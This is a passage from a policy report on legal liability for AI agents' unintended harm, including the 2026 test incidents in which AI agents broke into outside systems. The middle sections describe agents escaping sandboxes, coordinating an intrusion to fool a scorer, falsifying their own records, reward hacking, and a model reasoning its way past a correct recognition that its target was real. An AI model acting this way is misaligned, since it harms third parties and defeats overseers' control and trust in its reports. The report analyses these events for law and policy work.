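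The British offence still needs a human fraudster. Slabe removes that requirement, leaving two things for the prosecution to prove:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The system's knowledge or intention is irrelevant.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes use inside the company as well as release to the public.

The company then has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence, with the burden of proof reversed because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards.

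American law has some precedents. The Supreme Court accepted in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975) that senior officers can be guilty of an offence their employees committed, even if they did not take part in it or know about it. Officers have a defence if they can show that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering.

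Slabe prefers a new offence to Diamantis's idea of treating algorithms as employees. Under Diamantis's idea, a company's precautions would not affect its guilt, and prosecutors would have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct and fit the AI system's actions into the definition of an existing crime. Slabe's offence requires only the harm and its connection to the company's system, so it avoids the problem that prevented prosecution in the hypothetical case of the hospital's false billing codes.

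This offence requires neither intent nor a human wrongdoer. The defendant would be an identifiable company that fears conviction, which matters because the offence is meant to deter. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes to change how the industry treats risk. The freight company would probably escape liability, since it deployed an agent but did not develop one. The model's developer would be the natural defendant, although a one-day outage at a port might not reach the offence's threshold.

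The proposal's effects depend heavily on how courts interpret "reasonable". Banks have had decades to learn what regulators expect, but the methods for controlling AI agents change every few months. A developer could run every test it knew of, and after an accident a court could still decide that it had missed an obvious one. Official guidance would help if the government kept it up to date. Without it, cautious companies might withdraw useful products, such as tools that find security flaws, while bolder ones kept theirs on the market and risked losing in court.

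### Strict liability in tort

Slabe explains that Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, puts the development of the most advanced AI in the same legal class as keeping wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however secure the cage. AI developers would likewise pay for the harm their systems caused, and the victim would not need to prove negligence. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that criminal law has a role, but that the need to prove intent could limit it.

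Critics worry that strict liability deters careful developers as well as careless ones. Another example with invented figures shows how far this is true. A developer's agents have a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident, and $1 million of precautions would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The table gives the developer's expected cost.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
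| No precautions | $5 million | $5 million |
| Precautions | $1 million | $2 million |

Precautions save the developer money under both rules, so strict liability still gives developers a reason to take care. But it costs a careful developer an extra $1 million, so some products that would be worth offering under negligence no longer are. Those products impose $1 million of expected harm on strangers, so there is a fair case for charging the developer. The case is weaker when a product brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it, such as patients helped by medical research, because the developer pays for all of the harm but receives only part of the gain.

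Slabe accepts strict liability for compensation but not for crime. A criminal conviction condemns the defendant as well as taking its money, and it means less if a company can be convicted despite doing everything right. The US Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Weil's rule requires neither intent nor fault, but it works only if victims can find the developer and the developer can afford to pay.

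### Agents that hire people

An AI agent can also do harm by hiring people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents offer people paid errands. One advertisement was for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could hire a driver, a locksmith and someone to watch a door in the same way, without any of them knowing they were helping with a burglary. Likewise, the drivers hired in the imagined kidnapping rehearsal thought they were arranging a surprise party.

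The workers may then lack criminal intent, and the agent has no guilty mind that a court would recognise. Krook considers three ways the user may also escape prosecution. The user may have given a lawful instruction that the agent exceeded, may be anonymous, or may have given a criminal order to a team of agents that then hired people, which spreads responsibility across a long chain.

Krook would hold users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would create intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would have corporate governance duties and face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Krook considers holding the agent itself responsible, as Arbel and colleagues recommend, but rejects the idea as impractical.

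These rules relax the requirement of intent but rely even more on identifiable people. When the user is anonymous, the police may still be able to find the worker, who turned up in person and was paid through a platform. The problem is that the person easiest to find may know the least about the plan, like the backup driver whom prosecutors charged after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Whether a worker is liable depends largely on which risks count as common knowledge. Most couriers know not to carry a stranger's sealed parcel through customs, but a locksmith who opens a door for a customer with a plausible story is doing ordinary work. Strict liability would discourage such work without giving the locksmith any way to discover the agent's plan.

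### The AI LEAD Act and a change to the hacking law

The AI LEAD Act would put some of these ideas into American product law. Its sponsors, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, announced it in the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). In the announcement, Hawley compares AI systems to a defective toy car, whose manufacturer parents can sue if the car injures their child. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would let a claimant sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care".

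This is milder than Weil's rule. A claimant who blames the design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. After the break-in at the port, the claimant might offer as the alternative an agent that asks for permission before using a password it finds. If nobody could have foreseen the break-in, the claim would probably fail. The bill does help people who cannot inspect a model's workings, because a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

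The bill does not require intent for developers to be liable, but it still does for many deployers. The freight company would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the agent, or had intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. However, if the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be held liable in its place. A foreign developer would also have to name a permanent resident of the United States to receive legal papers before it could offer its system there. Both provisions are meant to ensure that victims have someone to sue.

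It is less certain that the port could sue under the new law. The headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of those who may sue contains individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, and does not mention companies. The law might also deter careful developers, though this is less of a worry than with Weil's proposal, because a claimant who blames the design must normally identify something the developer could have done better.

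BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows that the bill has been in committee since 29 September 2025, the day Durbin introduced it. It will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed a more direct approach, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and had failed to take reasonable precautions.

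The freight company's managers, who knew nothing, would again escape liability. The developer might not, because many models can now hack and their developers know it. However, "should have known" is a negligence standard, a weak basis for the prison terms that Murphy has suggested executives could face. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, also doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like this one are supposed to be neutral between technologies. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes him as ruling out a charge under the present statute for the recent intrusions by AI agents.

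The two senators had introduced their bill by 1 October (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), and there is no sign that it has passed either chamber. Related ideas are at an earlier stage. In September senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Unlike a lawsuit, such a duty could take effect before an accident. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

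### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to stop a system while it is still doing harm. They would have to maintain the technical ability to halt a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the developer to use any of these controls. An appeal to the department would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

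The bill applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
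- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

This bill departs further than any other discussed here from the assumption that a human bad actor is behind the harm. It explicitly mentions unintended conduct and does not require a human user. If the dead owner's web shop ran on a large developer's hosted model, the developer could suspend the account and the false invoices would stop. The bill still assumes that a company controls the system and would rather obey than pay the fines.

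The freight company's agent fits the definitions less well. It caused far less than $100 million of damage, and it pursued the goal it had been given, but by means that nobody wanted. A definition of lost control based on goals may miss an agent that goes wrong only in its methods. The developer could still choose to use its shutdown tools, since the bill requires it to be able to suspend accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law.

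A shutdown duty works only while the developer controls the system. Lieu acknowledged in August that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. He explains in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that a company cannot fix such a model once people have copied it. An escaped copy of a closed model presents the same problem, because the developer could switch off all its own servers while the copy kept running elsewhere.

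The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced began during such a test, with an unreleased model. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, before that disclosure, so they may not have had such a case in mind.

The bill, H.R. 9917, has been before Congress since 23 July 2026, and in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the session ends. If it lapses, he will be well placed to reintroduce it because he has won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats for the next Congress.

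The shutdown duty, strict liability and the failure-to-prevent offence would all fail if no developer was within reach, so they have a common-cause weakness of their own. Suppose that a developer is within reach in 90 per cent of cases of unintended harm. Each of the three rules fails 30 per cent of the time in those cases and 95 per cent of the time in the rest. All three then fail together with probability

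0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.110

or 11 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if their failures were independent. They would still be well worth having. Added to the original four instruments in the earlier invented example, they would reduce joint failure from 6.6 to about 0.8 per cent, even if they did nothing against directed harm and the original four worked no better when a developer was within reach. But nearly four-fifths of the unintended harm that still got through would come from the one case in ten where there was no developer to fine, sue or order to pull the plug.

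## Who intended the harm in the AI intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins happened during tests of the models, and there is no evidence that anyone asked the models to attack those organisations.

These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether serious harm requires a person with bad intentions. They also show how much people's decisions can contribute to harm that nobody wanted.

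### The test that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI measures a new model's hacking ability to decide which safeguards the model needs. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, closed computing environments that it believed it had cut off from the internet. To see the most its models could do, it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

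Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the others on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had no plans to release. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the research model. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

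On 8 July agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. Some used this service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their test, and they found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands on 41 machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way they used an account belonging to a customer of a second company and broke into an application belonging to a customer of a third.

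OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. No human coordinated this work. Some agents took on the coordination themselves, and one of them sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

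OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software service, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but a day later the agents had a new message board.

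OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents either did not know about the message board at the time or did not see why it mattered. It also accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

A prosecutor trying to prove recklessness would start with these weeks, but the people who approved the restart may not have seen the messages. A court might overcome this problem by combining what different employees knew, because OpenAI's employees, unlike the hypothetical hospital's, knew some of the relevant facts.

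OpenAI also looks much like the operator that Alston & Bird consider to be in a weak position, since it had disabled safety controls and received warnings. But the warnings its staff describe were about agents attacking OpenAI's own service and reaching the internet, so they do not show that OpenAI knew the agents would enter another company's network. Even a reckless company does not necessarily have the intent required for the main offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

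### How OpenAI learned of the intrusion

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

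Accounts differ on how much Hugging Face helped OpenAI connect its agents to the attack. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI says that it investigated, concluded that its agents were probably involved, and informed Hugging Face. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* gives much the same account. The detailed chronology later in OpenAI's report gives Hugging Face a larger role. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

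The detailed version is more convincing because it shows how each company's evidence confirmed the other's. It also suggests that Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's own account.

### What the agents were trying to do

Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, because no one can reach the flag through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for a way to cheat.

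Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents would have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

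OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR thinks most were more interested in how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, with many interested in both. An AI model sorted the agents into these categories, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the difference between the two accounts may not mean much.

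The agents' written reasoning suggests that they often knew they lacked permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR scanned samples of 10 to 30 records and often found agents acknowledging that their behaviour was unintended. It found none that had decided the attack was part of the task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

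The agents had reasons beyond their own scores. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the others even though this ruined their own chances of passing. In the sample of 100, a quarter cited an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, as a reason for joining. METR suggests that agents may have treated such requests as instructions. If so, they were following instructions from other agents rather than from a person.

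Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. A court would often treat this as a sign of guilt in a human defendant, although METR found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and saw no case of one trying to deceive people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR reports that about 7 per cent of the records it reviewed contained false entries, all of them small tests. The two may be describing different logs, but METR's finding makes it harder to rely on an agent's record of what it did.

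METR's findings have other limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. It also had to let OpenAI remove confidential details, although it says any important omissions are marked. The roughly 1,300 records were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Still, the records preserve the reasoning of hundreds of agents as they decided to join the attack, which is more evidence than investigators usually have about a human gang.

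OpenAI traces the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not want. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI's staff wanted a persistent problem-solver, and the training rewarded persistence even when the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do. The staff therefore strongly influenced the agents' behaviour, but did not want any of them to break into Hugging Face.

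### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it found its first suspicious cases that day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

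Claude's task in each run was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that it uses for customers, but the models had been through their usual safety training.

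Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models involved, could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in and extracted credentials, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real but continued.

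After a long effort to open an account on a public software registry, including a search for a phone number, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package there. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude took the company's credentials and used them to go further into its network. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

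The third model, an unreleased one Anthropic was using for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees a possible sign in these three incidents that newer models behave better. It rightly warns against reading much into them, because they differed in many respects besides the model. Also, a model that stops only after breaking in has already carried out an intrusion.

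The other two disclosures are less informative. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta said a "misconfiguration" in a test let a model reach the internet, where it hacked another company, and that Google had made a similar disclosure by late September. Meta's explanation resembles Anthropic's, but an open connection alone does not show whether the model knew its target was real.

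### Misaligned or misinformed

There are two explanations for these intrusions. A model may know that an act is outside its task and do it anyway because it helps complete the task, which is misaligned behaviour. Or a model may do roughly what people asked, in an environment they described to it incorrectly. The table compares each model's instructions with what it concluded.

| Model | Instructions | Conclusion about the target | Response |
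|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Use only the specified flaw | Real, and outside the task | Most joined or continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find the flag; there is no internet access | Real, though in two of four runs supposedly part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find the flag; there is no internet access | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued |
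| Anthropic's unreleased model | Find the flag; there is no internet access | Simulated, then real | Stopped |

One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask whether accurate information would have prevented the harm. It probably would have in the case of Anthropic's unreleased model, which stopped when it worked out the truth. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. They were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, which gave them a motive, but they correctly believed that Hugging Face was real and that nobody had authorised the attack.

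Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for the unreleased model but too generous for Opus 4.7, which accounted for four of the six runs. Anthropic says that models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the Opus 4.7 incident mentions this reasoning in only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because its instructions were false, but it had also found the truth and then argued its way back to a more convenient conclusion.

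The distinction could matter in court if a legislature adopted Diamantis's idea of treating a company's algorithms as its employees. Human security testers who honestly believed that a server was part of their exercise would have a good defence to a charge of intentional unauthorised access. By the same reasoning, the unreleased Claude model would be innocent for most of its run, while the OpenAI agents' own words would be strong evidence against them. Two companies that both wanted a harmless test could then face very different criminal liability because of what their models believed.

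For the victims, the explanation makes little difference. The security company lost its credentials to a model that thought it was playing a game.

### A company behind every agent

In all four developers' cases, no human is known to have intended the intrusion. These cases refute the claim that serious hacking always has a human bad actor behind it. Most of the assumption's other parts still held. Unlike the web shop whose owner had died, each model had a company that had built it, set its task and could switch it off. OpenAI, for instance, stopped all use of its research model on 25 July.

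Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company did not begin notifying victims until 27 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of the month had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had never searched its records, they might not have known that they had anyone to sue. The reply that a responsible company can be found holds here partly because the companies came forward, and a less scrupulous developer might have kept quiet.

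The tests were also unusual because the developers had deliberately lowered their safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies have an interest in making these claims. METR thought it likely that OpenAI's filters would have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but did not test this.

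The intrusions are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent, such as the freight company's, would break into a stranger's network. Some evidence suggests that the wider problem extends beyond a few tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Because the total includes faked results, which are much less serious than hacking a company, it is a poor measure of how often serious harm occurs.

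### Federal investigators and Congress

*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment in July. In mid-September its director, Kash Patel, answered questions about the intrusions at a congressional hearing. Tucker quotes him saying the bureau should use its resources to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Patel added that the authorities could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then altered and spread.

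These remarks rest almost entirely on the human-bad-actor assumption. Patel described a developer with criminal aims and an innocent developer whose model falls into a criminal's hands. OpenAI and Anthropic fit neither description, because no criminal was involved at any stage. But Patel was discussing his spending priorities as the bureau's director, which do not determine what the law forbids.

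Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". Former officials disagree about whether anyone has. Michael Zweiback, who led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly, but would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, once a senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it. By 24 September the FBI had announced no investigation, and there has been no sign of a prosecution since.

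This is some of the best evidence for the argument that criminal law would fail. The attack was public, the victim was known, and the company had published a detailed account, yet the head of the main investigating agency looked for an intent that was not there. But it is weaker evidence than an acquittal or a court ruling would be, because no prosecutor has yet tried to bring a case.

Congress has paid more attention to how OpenAI ran the test. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking stronger action after its researchers learned what the agents were doing. He asked for internal documents and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The Next Web notes that such a letter is not a subpoena and that many produce little. It adds that part of the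 question was already answered in OpenAI's own timeline. It was still unclear why the tests restarted in July, who approved the restart, and whether anyone had passed on the warning from May. House Democrats had already sent 23 questions, with answers due in August.

New legislation has been slower. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating in September. It also reports that California had enacted a law under which independent organisations will assess the risks of new frontier models on the market. That law does not depend on anyone's intent, but it might have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to put that model on the market.

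### The state attorneys general

State officials moved faster than the federal government and relied on different laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI and told it to preserve evidence. Brenna Bird, the Iowa Attorney General, complained that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool got into other networks. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also criticizes inadequate safeguards and oversight. Neither official suggested that OpenAI wanted the attack. A group of 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry.

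Individual states then used their existing powers to investigate. Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, whose Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2 November 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

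Private litigants had gone to court before the states. A lawsuit reported at the end of September argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and asks a judge to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, explains that the state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it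 out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The alleged mental state is knowledge of a danger, which the company's own technical report may help the state prove. The claim does not require anyone to have wanted the break-in. If the court accepts it, there will be a strong civil precedent for the reply that the law can reach a responsible company. As of early December, the case was less than three weeks old.

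The lawsuit also concerns incidents that outsiders know little about. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state says OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

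It therefore matters whether developers have to report such incidents. The EU AI Act imposes a duty to report serious incidents, which The Next Web says applies to the attack on Hugging Face. In the United States, OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for national safety rules that would require written notice whenever a model gets round security controls. Such a rule would apply regardless of who intended the harm, and it would give the authorities a chance to act on the next warnings before an agent reached someone else's network.

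## Whether access restrictions cover a model inside the company that built it

Developers can tighten access restrictions faster than any of the other three instruments because they don't need a court or a new law. But they designed these restrictions mainly to control what outsiders do with a model, and a model can misbehave before any outsider has access to it. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so OpenAI had no outside users to vet.

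### Programmes for vetted users

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing for what they protect. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. At the launch in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large partners and more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first members, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June. The organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

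By November, security teams and biologists could apply for the latest version through two verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic normally keeps these users' data for 30 days to look for signs of misuse.

OpenAI admits more people and gives the better-vetted ones more, a contrast that Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) drew in April. Its trusted access scheme, now part of a product range called Daybreak, works in four steps:

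1. An organisation or an adult individual applies and describes the defensive work it has in mind. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use.
2. OpenAI approves the applicant for one of two tiers. With Daybreak Blue, some general models refuse fewer requests. Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for, adds models with special training in hacking. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval.
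3. An administrator turns the access on for chosen employees or projects.
4. The user switches it on for a particular request. Otherwise the standard safeguards apply.

In May 2026 OpenAI published an example of the difference this makes, using a request for code to exploit a flaw that was already public. GPT-5.5 refused the request when it came from an ordinary user. For a vetted user, it wrote the code and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, also agreed to run the attack against a live website.

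OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of more advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its filters on and 2.0 per cent for Daybreak Blue users, for whom OpenAI removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on these requests therefore came from its training rather than its filters.

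### Weaker models and classifiers

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released under two names with different safeguards. Vetted security organisations get Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, and everyone else gets Fable 5. Fable 5 uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at first, and some of those requests were harmless, because Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious.

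Classifiers can also check answers. In biology, Anthropic uses them to detect both a request for a restricted task and a harmful output.

These safeguards seem fairly strong against people who try to trick them. Outside testers in a reward scheme spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

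A weaker replacement model may be just as inclined to misbehave as the original. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, about the same as Opus 4.8. An agent that tends to take illegal shortcuts might therefore keep trying them after the switch, with less skill. It might still succeed. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model in the weaker series, broke into a real company in four of Anthropic's test runs.

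### Checking the user or checking the action

Vetting assumes that the danger comes from a person with bad intentions, so the honest freight company would have passed easily. Classifiers don't depend on that assumption, because they can detect attack code whether a spy asked for it or an agent started writing it without being asked.

A classifier might still miss the freight company's agent, because logging in with a valid password looks like ordinary office work. OpenAI's "auto-review" has a better chance of catching it. Before an agent takes an action that needs special permission, a second model examines the action and either blocks it or asks the user, who in this case would presumably have said no.

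OpenAI accepts that vetting is not enough. It warns that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", and strongly encourages Daybreak customers to turn auto-review on, but does not require it. Customers with the most permissive models can therefore leave auto-review off, even though it is the check that would matter most if the problem were the model rather than the customer.

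The table shows what happened to each restriction in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Restriction | What the developer checks | In OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The user's identity and purpose | Irrelevant, since OpenAI was the user |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Off |
| Auto-review | An agent's next action | Off |

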